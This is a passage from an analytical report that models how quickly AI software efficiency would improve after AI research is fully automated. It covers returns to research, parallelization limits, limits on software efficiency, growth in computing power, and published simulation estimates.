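| 0.5 | 0.30 | 23% | 1.8 | 1.0 | 13 |
| 0.6 | 0.20 | 15% | 2.7 | 1.5 | 19 |
| 0.7 | 0.13 | 9% | 4.2 | 2.1 | 29 |
| 0.8 | 0.075 | 5% | 7.2 | 3.0 | 50 |
| 0.9 | 0.033 | 2% | 16 | 4.6 | 114 |

A speedup below 1 means software is improving more slowly than it did before automation. At an r of 0.4, this happens within the first year, even though the company has far more research labour than it had with human staff. At an r of 0.9, software progress would take more than nine years to slow to its old pace.

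Total AI progress returns to its old pace sooner than software progress does, because with no growth in computing power, software has to improve twice as fast as before to keep total progress at its old pace. With an initial speedup of 8, software slows to twice its old pace after three times the first halving time. At an r of 0.7, that takes about 13 months, compared with 29 months for software to return to its own old pace.

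The halving time is much more sensitive to r when r is close to 1. Raising r from 0.4 to 0.6 adds a month and a half, while raising it from 0.7 to 0.9 adds a year. Most estimates of r are near 1 and have wide ranges, so it is hard to predict from them how long a fading speedup would last.

The halving time is also inversely proportional to both f and p. At an r of 0.7, it would be 17 months with an initial speedup (f) of 2 and about one month with an initial speedup of 32. If f stays at 8, it ranges from two to eight months across the range for p. If software had been doubling every six months before automation instead of every three, all the times in the table would be twice as long.

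These figures all keep r constant. In Davidson and Houlden's simulation, each doubling of software subtracts the same amount from r, so r reaches zero at the effective limit. Their central case puts that limit about 44 doublings away. If r started at 0.7 and fell this way, the pace would first halve after about 3.3 months instead of 4.2. They warn that the rule could easily be wrong in either direction. Returns might hold up until software is almost at the limit, or they might worsen much earlier, perhaps because large improvements need huge experiments that the company can't run.

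Even the idea that r is roughly constant far from the limit rests on indirect evidence. The appendix to Eth and Davidson's Forethought report supports it partly with experience curves, in which a product's cost falls by a constant proportion each time its cumulative production doubles. Transistors and solar panels have followed such curves for decades, across several orders of magnitude. But these curves track cumulative production rather than research effort, and Eth and Davidson describe most of their evidence as speculative or indirect. If r drifted for some other reason, the pace wouldn't fall like 1/t. The early months would change least, because software would still be close to the conditions in which researchers estimated r.

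### Why a larger jump fades faster

Once the fade is well under way, δg₀t is much larger than 1, and the formula for the pace is close to

g ≈ 1/(δt)

The starting pace, g₀, no longer appears in the formula. Two companies with the same r and p therefore eventually improve their software at almost the same rate, even if research became 32 times as fast at one and 8 times as fast at the other. The next table shows this for an r of 0.7 and a p of 0.3, with all speedups relative to the pace of software progress before automation.

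| Initial speedup | After one year | After three years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.2 | 0.64 |
| 8 | 2.1 | 0.84 |
| 32 | 2.6 | 0.91 |
| No limit | 2.8 | 0.94 |

A company with an initial speedup of 32 starts out 16 times as fast as one with a speedup of 2, but after a year it is only about twice as fast. After three years it is about 40% faster. Even if the initial speedup were unlimited, after a year software would be improving less than three times as fast as before automation.

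This happens because ideas get harder to find as research progresses, not as time passes, so the company with the larger jump reaches the hard ideas sooner. In this example, research that starts at 32 times the old pace slows to 8 times after about three months. From then on, it slows just as research that started at 8 times did, but about three months later. Although the two companies' paces converge, the one with the larger jump keeps its lead in software and stays far ahead in what its AI can do.

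So disagreements about f, and about how much scarce compute would limit the initial speedup, matter most for the first months. After a year or two, the pace depends mainly on r and p. To forecast its progress two years after automation, a company would learn more from measuring how fast its returns were worsening than from measuring its initial speedup precisely.

### Whether extra AI researchers stay useful

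The formula treats p as a constant, so doubling the number of AI researchers raises the pace by the same proportion whether the company already has a thousand of them or a billion. Trammell (2026), head of economics at Epoch AI, calls this implausible in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. Trammell gives the example of engineers trying to make a robot factory more productive. However many engineers join the team, they can't double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find possible improvements, put them in place and test them, probably several times over.

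Better tools could change that. For instance, an accurate simulator of the production line would let engineers test many changes at once. Trammell calls such tools "parallelization technology" and treats them as a separate input to research. Progress then depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the technology for dividing up their work and combining the results. Systems that coordinate teams of AI agents are an early example of this technology in AI research.

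More chips don't remove the problem, because training runs and experiments consist partly of computations that have to wait for earlier ones. Extra chips allow more experiments at a time without making each one shorter. A million AI researchers also need to avoid duplicating each other's plans and to learn from each other's results. That may be hard for copies of one model, since they tend to share biases. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

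Trammell then considers what happens when the usual measure of returns favours an explosion:

- If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as the supply of research labour, the usual result holds and progress explodes.
- If it improves more slowly than the supply of labour but faster than technology in general, progress still explodes, but later.
- If it improves only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it keep rising.

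In Trammell's model, r must therefore still be above 1 for an explosion to occur, but that is no longer enough. This makes a speedup without an explosion somewhat more likely than estimates of r alone suggest. Trammell still thinks automating research will probably lead to an explosion.

If the speedup is already fading, the same constraint would make it fade faster. Suppose the number of AI researchers a company could use productively doubled only once for every two doublings of software. With r at 0.7 and the other central values, the pace would first halve after about 1.9 months instead of 4.2. If the number of useful AI researchers couldn't grow at all after the initial jump, the pace would first halve after about 1.3 months, as if the company had stopped using its software gains to add research labour. These figures are probably too pessimistic, because they treat every software gain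 as extra copies. A limit on how many copies are useful wouldn't stop each one from becoming smarter, and Trammell expects research judgement to improve much faster in AI systems than it can in people.

The constraint might not limit the first jump, even if it limits later growth. AI researchers can start with identical training and context and share code and experiment logs without years of education, so they may be much easier to coordinate than people. Trammell thinks switching from human to AI researchers could bring a large, one-time increase in how many can usefully work together. If so, a company could get a large jump followed by a steeper fade than the formula gives, as the number of AI researchers grew beyond what its tools could coordinate.

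Nobody knows how tight this constraint would be, and Trammell says researchers have barely studied it. One proposed experiment would give larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measure how much progress each group made in a fixed time. It would be hard to separate the losses from working in parallel from the losses that come as a problem gets harder. p and β represent these two kinds of loss, so an experiment that separated them would also show how fast the speedup should fade.

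## How many orders of magnitude of efficiency it adds

An order of magnitude (OOM) is a factor of ten. If the initial speedup is 8 and r is 0.7, software improves by about 4.6 OOMs in the first year after full automation, compared with 1.2 at the old pace. These figures measure software by its usefulness to research, but in the units people normally use for AI progress, the first-year gain is about two years' worth.

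### Adding up a fading pace

The pace of progress falls as software improves, following g = g₀ × S^(−δ), so the total gain is the sum of a shrinking pace. Since g is the growth rate of S, dS/dt = g₀ × S^(1−δ). This means that S^δ rises steadily, by δg₀ per unit of time. If S starts at 1, then

S(t) = (1 + δg₀t)^(1/δ)

and the number of OOMs gained by time t is log₁₀(1 + δg₀t)/δ.

If software doubled every three months before automation and the initial speedup is 8, it initially doubles at a rate of 32 times a year, so g₀ is about 22 per year. With r at 0.7 and p at 0.3, δ is about 0.129 and δg₀ is about 2.85. After a year the bracket is 3.85, and raising that to the power 1/0.129 gives a 36,000-fold improvement. The table repeats the calculation for other values of r. All figures in this section without a named source are new calculations from the model in Davidson and Houlden's Forethought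 paper.

| r | OOMs of software in the first year | Improvement | Years of software progress | Years of total AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old pace | 1.2 | 16-fold | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.4 | 2.3 | 200-fold | 1.9 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 2.9 | 880-fold | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| 0.6 | 3.7 | 4,700-fold | 3.1 | 1.5 |
| 0.7 | 4.6 | 36,000-fold | 3.8 | 1.9 |
| 0.8 | 5.7 | 470,000-fold | 4.7 | 2.4 |
| 0.9 | 7.2 | 16 million-fold | 6.0 | 3.0 |

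The values in the last column are half those in the column before it because Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent AI progress to software and half to growth in computing power. Effective compute, which is physical computing power multiplied by software efficiency, has grown about tenfold a year. Software's half of that growth, measured on a logarithmic scale, is a factor of about 3.2 a year.

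The even split is a rough assumption. At an r of 0.7, the figure would rise from 1.9 years to 2.5 if software had driven two thirds of recent progress, and fall to 1.3 if it had driven a third.

At an r of 0.4, automation only makes up for the missing growth in computing power, and AI advances about as much in the year as it would have anyway. Achieving three years of total progress in one year requires an r of about 0.9. OpenAI took three years to get from GPT-2 to GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, and three more to get to its reasoning model o3. At an r of 0.7, the first year would deliver roughly two thirds as much progress as either step.

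### What an OOM of software means

Davidson and Houlden derive the baseline of 16-fold a year from Epoch AI's estimate that training efficiency doubles every eight or nine months. They shorten the doubling time to six months to include improvements made after the main training run, such as fine-tuning and scaffolding. Then they halve it to three months to count gains in capability as well as extra copies, so one OOM of training efficiency counts as two OOMs of software.

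Prices give a loose check on the baseline. David Roodman and Lynette Bye of Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the price of AI was falling 13-fold a year. That is close to the baseline of 16-fold, but cheaper hardware also lowers prices, and the price of a fixed level of ability doesn't reflect gains in ability.

The years in the table are easier to interpret than the OOMs. A 36,000-fold improvement in software doesn't mean that the company can run 36,000 times as many AI researchers. Davidson and Houlden cite Ryan Greenblatt's estimate that a million times as much effective compute might bring 1,000 times as many copies, thinking four times as fast and significantly more capable. In their model, that million-fold gain is six years of total progress, or about 14 OOMs of software. The extra copies account for three of those OOMs, and the faster thinking accounts for about one more, based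 on the model's exponents. The remaining ten would have to come from greater ability, which is the most speculative part of the conversion.

The gain also depends on the other inputs. With r at 0.7, the first year brings 1.8 OOMs if the initial speedup is 2 and 8.5 if it is 32. Lowering p from 0.6 to 0.15 raises the gain from 3.2 to 6.0 OOMs. If software had been doubling every six months before automation instead of every three, the first year would bring only 3.0 OOMs, but that would be five years of software progress instead of 3.8, because the speedup would fade later.

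### How early the gain comes

At an r of 0.7, the first three months add 1.8 OOMs of efficiency, or 40% of the first year's total. The next three quarters add 1.2, 0.9 and 0.7. The second year adds 1.9, hardly more than the first three months, and the third adds 1.2, about the same as a year at the old pace.

The lower r is, the more of the gain comes at the start. The first three months account for 52% of the first year's gain when r is 0.4 and 31% when r is 0.9. At a constant pace, they would account for 25%.

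The value of r makes little difference at first. After three months, software has improved by 1.2 OOMs if r is 0.4 and by 2.2 if r is 0.9, which is between one and two years of software progress in either case. After a year, the figures are 2.3 and 7.2. Even if r is well below 1, progress in the first three months would therefore be much faster than usual, as long as the initial speedup is about 8. With an initial speedup of 2, software would improve by only about half an OOM in that time.

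### The gain before progress returns to normal

Software progress falls back to its old pace when S^δ equals f. At that point the total gain is log₁₀(f)/δ orders of magnitude. The table shows this gain for an initial speedup of 8, and the gain the old pace would have produced in the same time. The last column is the difference between the two, calculated before rounding.

| r | Months until the old pace returns | OOMs gained | OOMs at the old pace | Extra OOMs |
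|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 8 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 13 | 3.0 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| 0.6 | 19 | 4.5 | 1.9 | 2.6 |
| 0.7 | 29 | 7.0 | 3.0 | 4.1 |
| 0.8 | 50 | 12 | 5.1 | 7.0 |
| 0.9 | 114 | 27 | 11 | 16 |

The old pace would have delivered 42% of the gain whatever the value of r, because that share depends only on f. The share is 72% for an initial speedup of 2 and 28% for one of 32, so a small speedup mostly brings forward progress that would have happened during the same period anyway.

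Subtracting the progress expected at the old pace probably understates the benefit of automation. The old pace depended on hiring more researchers and buying more chips every year. A company that stopped buying chips and didn't automate would presumably have slowed down, so a fairer comparison would subtract less.

The company also keeps its lead for a while after its pace drops below what it was before automation. At an r of 0.4, a rival that somehow kept up the old pace would catch up about 32 months after automation, two years after the speedup ended. At an r of 0.7, catching up would take more than nine years.

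### The lasting effect of extra labour

A one-off increase in research labour raises the level of software permanently, even though its effect on the pace fades. Suppose a company could run J times as many AI researchers at every level of software, perhaps by taking chips away from its customers and leaving those for experiments alone. The starting pace would be J^p times as high. Once the fade is well under way, S is close to (δg₀t)^(1/δ), so software ends up J^(p/δ) times as good as it would otherwise have been. Substituting δ = p(1/r − 1) removes p and leaves

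J^(r/(1−r))

The exponent comes from a series of shrinking gains. Permanently doubling labour eventually doubles cumulative research, which adds r doublings of software efficiency. The number of AI researchers that the same chips can run then also grows by r doublings, and their work adds another r² doublings of efficiency, and so on. The total is r + r² + r³ + …, which equals r/(1−r) as long as r is below 1. If r is 0.7, the gains are 0.7, 0.49, 0.34 and so on, for a total of 2.33 doublings, compared with 0.7 without the feedback loop.

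| r | Exponent | Lasting gain from twice the labour | Lasting gain from ten times the labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.67 | 1.6 | 4.6 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 2.8 | 32 |
| 0.7 | 2.33 | 5 | 215 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 16 | 10,000 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 512 | 1 billion |

As r approaches 1, each term in the chain becomes almost as large as the one before, so the sum takes longer to converge and ends up much larger. At r = 1 the sum never converges, so the lasting gain has no limit.

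This formula also accounts for the gains in the previous table. With p at 0.3, getting an initial speedup of 8 entirely from more researchers would take about 1,000 times as many of them. Raising 1,000 to the power 2.33 gives 7 OOMs, which is the gain at an r of 0.7 before progress returns to its old pace.

The largest gains would take a very long time to appear. At an r of 0.9, doubling the labour makes software only 17 times better after one year, far short of the eventual 512. At an r of 0.7, it makes software 3.4 times better after a year, already most of the way to the eventual 5. The formula is therefore a poor guide to what a company would have after a year or two when r is near the threshold. It also assumes that r stays constant, which is very unlikely over 27 OOMs of improvement.

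### How far software can improve

There is an effective limit to how capable software can make given hardware. No software could make a pocket calculator think like a top scientist, for example. Davidson and Houlden estimate that after full automation, training efficiency could improve by another 6 to 16 orders of magnitude before reaching this limit.

They use human learning as an intermediate benchmark. They estimate that a human brain performs about 10²⁴ FLOP (basic arithmetic operations) over a lifetime of learning. They assume that training the first AI system able to automate research takes about 10²⁸ FLOP, which would make its training 4 OOMs less efficient than a person's. Allowing for uncertainty, they put this gap at 2 to 6 OOMs.

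They then list ways in which learning could be more efficient than it is in people.

| Possible improvement on human learning | Low guess | High guess |
|---|---|---|
| Much more data for a brain of the same size | 10 | 100,000 |
| More time spent on relevant material | 3 | 10 |
| Better material | 3 | 300 |
| No biological constraints on the learning algorithm | 3 | 100 |
| Combining and extending what makes some people cleverer | 3 | 10 |
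| Fundamentally better algorithms | 3 | 30 |
| Better coordination than language allows | 3 | 10 |

The largest factor comes from a 2022 DeepMind paper on how to divide a training budget, which found that a language model should learn from about 20 pieces of text for each of its parameters. A brain has around 10¹⁴ synapses, but at one observation a second it would take in only about 10⁹ observations in 30 years. Brains might follow a quite different rule, but if they followed this one, training a smaller brain for longer could achieve the same performance with over 4 OOMs less compute.

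Multiplying the low guesses gives about 4 orders of magnitude, and multiplying the high ones gives 14. Davidson and Houlden reduce the high figure to 10, partly because some of the factors may overlap. Adding the gap between AI and human learning gives the range of 6 to 16.

This is the weakest of the model's main inputs. There is no clear reason why better material should help by at most a factor of 300 instead of 3,000. When a critic raised this objection in an online discussion of the paper, Davidson agreed that the range should have been wider. The limit may also be too high, because measured gains have been much smaller. According to Davidson and Houlden, Epoch AI found that the compute needed to match GPT-2 fell by two orders of magnitude in three years, and it found no examples of much bigger gains over any period. But Epoch AI measured how much less compute developers needed to reproduce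 an old level of ability. The limit concerns how much ability they could get from a fixed amount of compute, which may leave more room for gains.

#### Converting the limit into software

The middle of the range is 11 orders of magnitude (OOMs) of training efficiency. At a tenfold gain per year, that equals 11 years of total AI progress. Achieving it would take 22 years of software progress, or 88 doublings, which is about 26 OOMs on the model's software scale.

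If each of the 11 years counted as four doublings, the limit would be only 44 doublings away. The simulation can't be using that count, because even the top of the range would then be 64 doublings. Ten years of total progress takes 80 doublings, and almost a fifth of the simulation's runs reach ten years.

The next table compares a constant r with one that falls steadily to zero at the limit, as in Davidson and Houlden's simulation. The limit is 88 doublings away and the initial speedup is 8.

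| r at the start | First-year OOMs, constant r | First-year OOMs, falling r | OOMs before the old pace returns, constant r | The same, falling r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.3 | 2.2 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| 0.7 | 4.6 | 4.2 | 7.0 | 5.1 |
| 0.9 | 7.2 | 6.0 | 27 | 8.7 |

A distant limit hardly affects the first year unless r starts near 1, but it changes the long-run totals much more. If r starts at 0.9, the limit cuts the gain before progress returns to normal from 27 OOMs to 8.7, and shortens the speedup from more than nine years to less than two and a half. The lasting gains calculated without a limit for r near 1 are therefore a poor guide to what would happen, except that they show something other than the starting value of r would end the speedup.

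### What the simulations found

Davidson and Houlden ran their model many times, each time drawing the initial speedup, r, p and the distance to the limit at random from their ranges. They report the share of runs in which software alone compressed a given amount of total AI progress into a short period.

| Total AI progress | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
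| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

They advise readers to take at most one significant figure seriously, and so give the one-year results as about 60% and about 20%.

These shares pool runs above and below the threshold, so they are too high if r turns out to be below 1. About 40% of the runs start with r below 1. With p at 0.3 and r constant, making three years of progress in one requires an initial speedup of 6 if r is exactly 1, 8 if it is 0.9, 12 if it is 0.8 and 21 if it is 0.7. If r is below about 0.65, the required speedup is more than 32, the top of the range. Across the ranges for f and p, roughly one in six runs that start below the threshold would make three years of progress in one, and fewer would if r falls along the way.

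Runs in which the speedup fades contribute almost nothing to the results for ten years of progress in one year. Progress that fast requires an initial speedup of 20 if r is exactly 1, and 58 if r is 0.9. Davidson and Houlden say it also requires that the limit on software efficiency be more than 10 OOMs away and that returns stay favourable until software is close to that limit. For 30 years of progress in one year, they think AI would need 30 OOMs of further efficiency gains or a radically new way of being built.

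The distance to the limit matters mainly for the more extreme outcomes. When Davidson later tried a much higher upper bound, the chance of three years of progress in one year hardly changed, while the chance of ten years in one rose by around ten percentage points. Since the limit is also the input with the least evidence, the 60% figure for three years is more reliable than the 20% figure for ten. Neither figure is a forecast for the case where r is below 1, for which the central values suggest one to three years of total progress in the first year.

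### Could progress stop within one OOM?

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett expect much less. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), they argue that a software-only explosion is unlikely and could run out after less than one OOM of efficiency improvement. Their argument doesn't depend on a low r, and they accept earlier estimates that an explosion would be about as likely as not if researchers' effort were the only input to research. But researchers also need data from experiments, and if effort and experiments are complements, progress can continue only until the company runs short of compute for experiments.

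They know of no good estimate of how complementary the two are in AI research, so they borrow one from manufacturing. A 2014 study by Oberfield and Raval estimated the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing at 0.7. Erdil and Barnett write that a value of 0.7 would be enough to end an explosion within an order of magnitude.

The arithmetic is correct, because complementarity lowers r as labour grows. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.7, an r that started at 1.2 would fall below 1 once labour had grown about 2.2-fold. Even an r that started at 1.8 would fall below 1 after a tenfold increase in labour.

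That only shows when progress would stop accelerating, and a fading speedup could still add a good deal after that. But in Davidson and Houlden's equation, an elasticity of 0.7 also limits the initial speedup to a factor of about 2.6, however many AI researchers the company runs. With their other central values, software would improve by about 1.7 OOMs in the roughly 11 months before progress returned to its old pace, which would have brought 1.1 of those OOMs anyway. In training efficiency, the whole gain is about 0.8 OOMs, so "less than an order of magnitude" is roughly right. A milder penalty for parallel work, applied only to the number of researchers, would raise that gain to 1.4 OOMs.

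At an r of 0.7, the simple model gives 4.6 OOMs of software in the first year, which by the same measure is 2.3 OOMs of training efficiency. The disagreement is therefore about whether a fading speedup would bring roughly one OOM of training efficiency or two to three, which is still a big difference but smaller than the gap between the headline figures.

The case for 0.7 is weak. The estimate may not apply to a company whose research labour rose 900-fold while its chips stayed the same, because labour and machines in factories have never been that far out of balance. Whitfill and Wu's conflicting estimates from AI companies neither support 0.7 nor rule it out. Experiments might also need less compute as software improved, which would relax the constraint.

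Erdil and Barnett also point out that, of the software fields they considered, AI has had both the fastest growth in experimental compute and the fastest software progress, each three- to fourfold a year. They take this as a sign that experiments matter, but acknowledge that it can't show whether compute and research effort are complements. Spending on AI has also risen quickly, which would have increased the number of researchers and chips together.

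They also point out that specialised software libraries, laboratory equipment and AI coding tools have already automated parts of research without dramatically speeding up science. This would be expected if research tasks complement each other, because the remaining human tasks hold up the rest. But full automation would remove those human tasks. As they admit, the history of partial automation provides little direct evidence on whether research labour as a whole can replace experiments.

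The coding tools from 2025 are also too recent to judge. A reader commenting on *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D*, a reply to Erdil and Barnett, objected that automated coding had only just become really good and that many organisations hadn't yet adapted to it. The years since then should be a better test. But David Owen and Lynette Bye of Epoch AI concluded in October 2026 that AI could not yet automate AI research, so human researchers are still a bottleneck.

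Erdil and Barnett call their own evidence low in quality and don't rule out an elasticity of 1 or more in AI research. Their argument justifies giving real weight to a gain of about one order of magnitude in training efficiency, but it doesn't justify treating that gain as the most likely result, because the calculation depends almost entirely on a number from another industry.

More analysis of past data may not settle the matter. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the existing data are too weak and the models too badly specified, and recommends targeted experiments instead. For example, a company could give teams of AI researchers the same fixed set of chips, make some teams a hundred times larger than others, and measure how much each team improved training efficiency before its progress slowed. If the largest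 teams soon did no better than much smaller ones, even with good coordination, Erdil and Barnett's estimate would look much more plausible.

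## What changes when computing power keeps growing

With a fixed stock of chips and an r below 1, software progress eventually drops below its old pace. But AI companies add chips every year, and after full automation each addition would let them run more AI researchers and more experiments. Progress would then settle at a constant pace instead of falling towards zero. If r is 0.7 and computing power keeps growing as fast as it has recently, software progress might settle at two to four times its old pace.

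### Where the pace settles

Ord includes computing power in the growth equation for AI research, then holds it constant on the assumption that software would improve much faster. If it grows instead, and experiments count as a separate input, the pace of software progress is proportional to

L^p × C^q × S^(−β)

where C is computing power and q measures how much the pace rises with more experiments. After full automation, L is proportional to C × S, because both extra chips and better software let the company run more AI researchers. The pace is therefore proportional to C^(p+q) × S^(−δ). If computing power grows at a steady rate c, then

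dg/dt = g(k − δg), where k = (p + q)c

Here k is the push from new chips, and δg is the drag from ideas getting harder to find, minus the help from better software. If the pace of progress, g, is above k/δ, the drag exceeds the push and progress slows. If g is below k/δ, progress speeds up, even though r is below 1. Either way, g settles at k/δ. With no new chips, k is zero and the equation reduces to the one for fixed computing power.

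In the equation that Davidson and Houlden simulate for Forethought, the penalty for parallel work applies to both labour and experiments, so p and q are both 0.3. If computing power grows fourfold a year, c is 1.39 and k is 0.83. With r at 0.7, δ is 0.129, so the pace settles at about 6.5 per year, which is 9.3 doublings of software a year, or one every 39 days.

The next table compares growing computing power with fixed computing power. All speedups are relative to software doubling every three months, the pace before automation in Davidson and Houlden's model. Like the other figures in this section without a named source, they are new calculations.

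| Initial speedup | After one year, fixed chips | After one year, growing chips | After three years, fixed chips | After three years, growing chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.2 | 2.2 | 0.64 | 2.3 |
| 8 | 2.1 | 3.4 | 0.84 | 2.5 |
| 32 | 2.6 | 3.9 | 0.91 | 2.5 |

When computing power keeps growing, all three cases approach a speedup of 2.3. A company that starts at 8 or 32 slows to that level, and one that starts at 2 speeds up slightly. The gap between the current doubling time and the final one halves about every ten months, whatever the value of r.

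With an initial speedup of 8 and a growing stock of chips, software improves by 5.7 orders of magnitude in the first year and 3.6 in the second, compared with 4.6 and 1.9 when the stock is fixed. The new chips also make AI better directly. Total AI progress in the first year is therefore equivalent to nearly three years, compared with 1.9 years when the stock is fixed.

This pace can't last forever. If the effective limit on software is 88 doublings away, the middle of Davidson and Houlden's range, a company making 9.3 doublings a year would reach it in less than ten years if nothing slowed it down first.

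### Two factors behind the long-run speedup

To find out how much of the settled pace is due to automation, we need to know what human researchers would have achieved with the same growth in chips. Their progress settles too. If the human workforce grows at a rate h, the push from growing inputs is ph + qc. Better software doesn't add any human researchers, so the drag is βg, and the pace settles at (ph + qc)/β. After automation, it settles at (p + q)c/(β − p). Since r is p/β, dividing the new pace by the old one gives

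long-run speedup = (p + q)c/(ph + qc) × 1/(1 − r)

The fraction on the left is the workforce factor. It is above 1 if new chips increase research labour faster than hiring did.

The feedback factor, 1/(1 − r), arises because better software adds more labour, which improves software further. If r is 0.7, each doubling of software that comes directly from new chips leads to further gains of 0.7 doublings, then 0.49, and so on, for a total of about 3.3 doublings including the first. A one-off increase in labour sets off the same chain of shrinking gains only once, so it raises the level of software but not its long-run growth rate. New chips arrive every year and set off the chain again, which keeps the growth rate higher.

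More experiments lead to better software. In this model, better software provides more AI researchers but no more computing power for experiments, so the feedback factor uses the returns to labour alone.

In a simple case, the labour share is 0.5, so p and q are equal. Computing power doubles twice a year, and each doubling brings one doubling of AI labour. The human workforce used to double once a year. The workforce factor is therefore (2 + 2)/(1 + 2), or 1.33. With r at 0.7, the feedback factor is 3.33, so software progress becomes about 4.4 times as fast. If software accounted for half of AI progress before automation and computing power keeps growing at the same rate, total progress becomes 0.5 + 0.5 × 4.4, or 2.7 times as fast.

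Davidson's *Speed-up calculator*, an online tool from Forethought, uses the same two factors. Users enter the growth rates of human researchers and computing power, the labour share, the value of r, and a parameter γ for how strongly extra computing power increases research labour. Davidson's quick best guesses give a speedup of 3.3 for software and 2.1 for total AI progress. In the simple case above, an r of 0.6 would also give 3.3.

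In an earlier online discussion, Davidson reached somewhat higher figures, assuming that labour and computing power grow equally fast before automation and that labour grows twice as fast afterwards. Labour would speed up because companies would use new chips to train more capable AI researchers as well as to run more of them. With a labour share of 0.5, the workforce factor is 1.5. An r of about 0.67 gives a feedback factor of 3, so software progress is 4.5 times as fast and total progress a bit less than 3 times as fast. If r is 0.5, the speedups drop to 3 for software and 2 for total progress.

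### Why the baseline matters

The speedup is 4.4 in the simple case and 2.3 in the table because the two use different baselines. Both assume an r of 0.7 and the same growth in computing power, and in both the pace settles at 9.3 doublings a year. The simple case compares that with the 2.1 doublings a year at which human researchers would have settled with the same returns, while the table compares it with the recent pace of software progress, which Davidson and Houlden estimate at four doublings a year.

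One possible explanation for the difference is that returns were better in the past and may worsen by the time of automation, as Davidson and Houlden expect. Part of the 4.4-fold speedup would then only offset the slowdown that human researchers would have faced, and progress would be 2.3 times as fast as today.

The other possibility is that having more chips makes new, easy improvements available, so computing power speeds up software progress in a way the formula leaves out. This effect would help both human and AI researchers, and the feedback loop would multiply it after automation. If the effect accounts for the whole difference, software would settle at nearly 16 doublings a year, 3.9 times the recent pace.

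The choice between 2.3 and 3.9 therefore depends on why software has improved so quickly, which past data can't easily show. The recent pace is the right baseline for estimating how different the world will feel from today, while judging what automation contributes requires a comparison with the pace that human researchers would have settled at.

### Sensitivity to r

The feedback factor rises steeply as r approaches 1. The next table keeps the other inputs from the simple case and shows speedups relative to human researchers with the same returns.

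| r | Feedback factor | Speedup of software progress | Speedup of total AI progress | Software doublings a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 1.6 | 2.7 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.7 | 1.8 | 4.0 |
| 0.6 | 2.5 | 3.3 | 2.2 | 6.0 |
| 0.7 | 3.3 | 4.4 | 2.7 | 9.3 |
| 0.8 | 5.0 | 6.7 | 3.8 | 16 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 13 | 7.2 | 36 |

Estimates of r are too imprecise to distinguish between most of these rows. Davidson's range of 2 to 3 times for total progress corresponds here to an r between about 0.55 and 0.73, which excludes many plausible values, both lower and higher. If r is 0.5 or less, software progress would settle at or below its recent pace of four doublings a year.

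The largest speedups in the table are the least likely to last. Suppose r starts at 0.9 but the initial speedup is only 2. After three years, software would be improving seven times as fast as it recently has, and the rate would still be rising towards the nine times at which it would settle. By then software would have gone through about 54 of the 88 doublings available before it reaches its limit, so r would probably have fallen well below 0.9. A multiplier of 10 or more is therefore better read as a sign that the company is close to the threshold than as a forecast of steady growth.

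### How much labour new chips provide

The simple case assumes that doubling computing power doubles research labour. This would be about right if the company only ran more copies of the same AI system, but it could also use the chips for larger training runs that produce more capable AI researchers. Davidson describes γ as the link between training compute and each researcher's productivity. However, the calculator multiplies growth in computing power by γ alone, so γ has to cover the extra copies too.

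In the simple case, a γ of 2 would raise the long-run speedup of software progress from 4.4 to 6.7, and a γ of 0.5 would lower it to 3.3. γ could be below 1 if most new chips go to customers or if adding more copies soon stops helping. Larger models also need more computing power to run, so a company can't use the same chips to get both the full benefit of better researchers and the full increase in their number.

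No one has directly measured γ for automated researchers. The evidence is the same mix of toy experiments and human productivity studies that Davidson and Houlden used to double their estimate of r for gains in capability, and it is unclear how much this evidence applies to research. Greater ability might bring much better choices of experiments, or AI researchers might need to see many more results before their judgement improved.

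Figures in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* imply that computing power at an AI laboratory grows about 3.7-fold a year, its research staff 2.3-fold and its software efficiency threefold, and that computing power accounts for about two thirds of research input. If efficiency gains only allow more copies of the AI to run, r is about 0.32 and software progress settles at 1.7 times its old pace. If every doubling of training efficiency or computing power counts as two doublings of labour, r is about 0.64 and software progress settles at about 4 times its old pace.

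One judgement about the value of better training thus changes the speedup of total AI progress from about 1.3 to 2.6. The effect is large because this judgement determines the estimates of how much labour both new chips and better software provide. Anyone who changes γ in the calculator should probably change r as well.

All these figures also depend on AI labour making up for a shortage of experiments. If the two are complements, the labour share falls towards zero as AI labour grows, which lowers the feedback factor to 1. In the simple case, the long-run speedup would be only 1.33 for software and about 1.2 for total progress. More efficient experiments could ease this limit, as they could with a fixed stock of chips.

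### If computing power grows more slowly

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) studies an extreme case in which experiments are the only input to better algorithms, so automation brings no speedup. It measures AI progress by the length of software tasks that AI can complete, where length is the time the tasks take people. In the paper's model, this length grows at a rate proportional to the growth rate of computing power, so halving the growth rate of computing power halves the rate of AI progress. This adjustment has a half-life of months while computing power grows quickly.

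To test part of the model, Whitfill and colleagues compared language models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, since each family used nearly the same algorithms throughout. Over about four orders of magnitude of training compute, the length of tasks the models could complete rose with compute at a similar rate in both families. A single slope explained about 91% of the variation, or 95% after adjusting for how efficiently the developers had divided compute between model size and data. Whitfill and colleagues don't consider this evidence decisive, since it comes from only two families and the gains seemed to level off for the largest models. The comparison also doesn't test whether researchers' labour matters.

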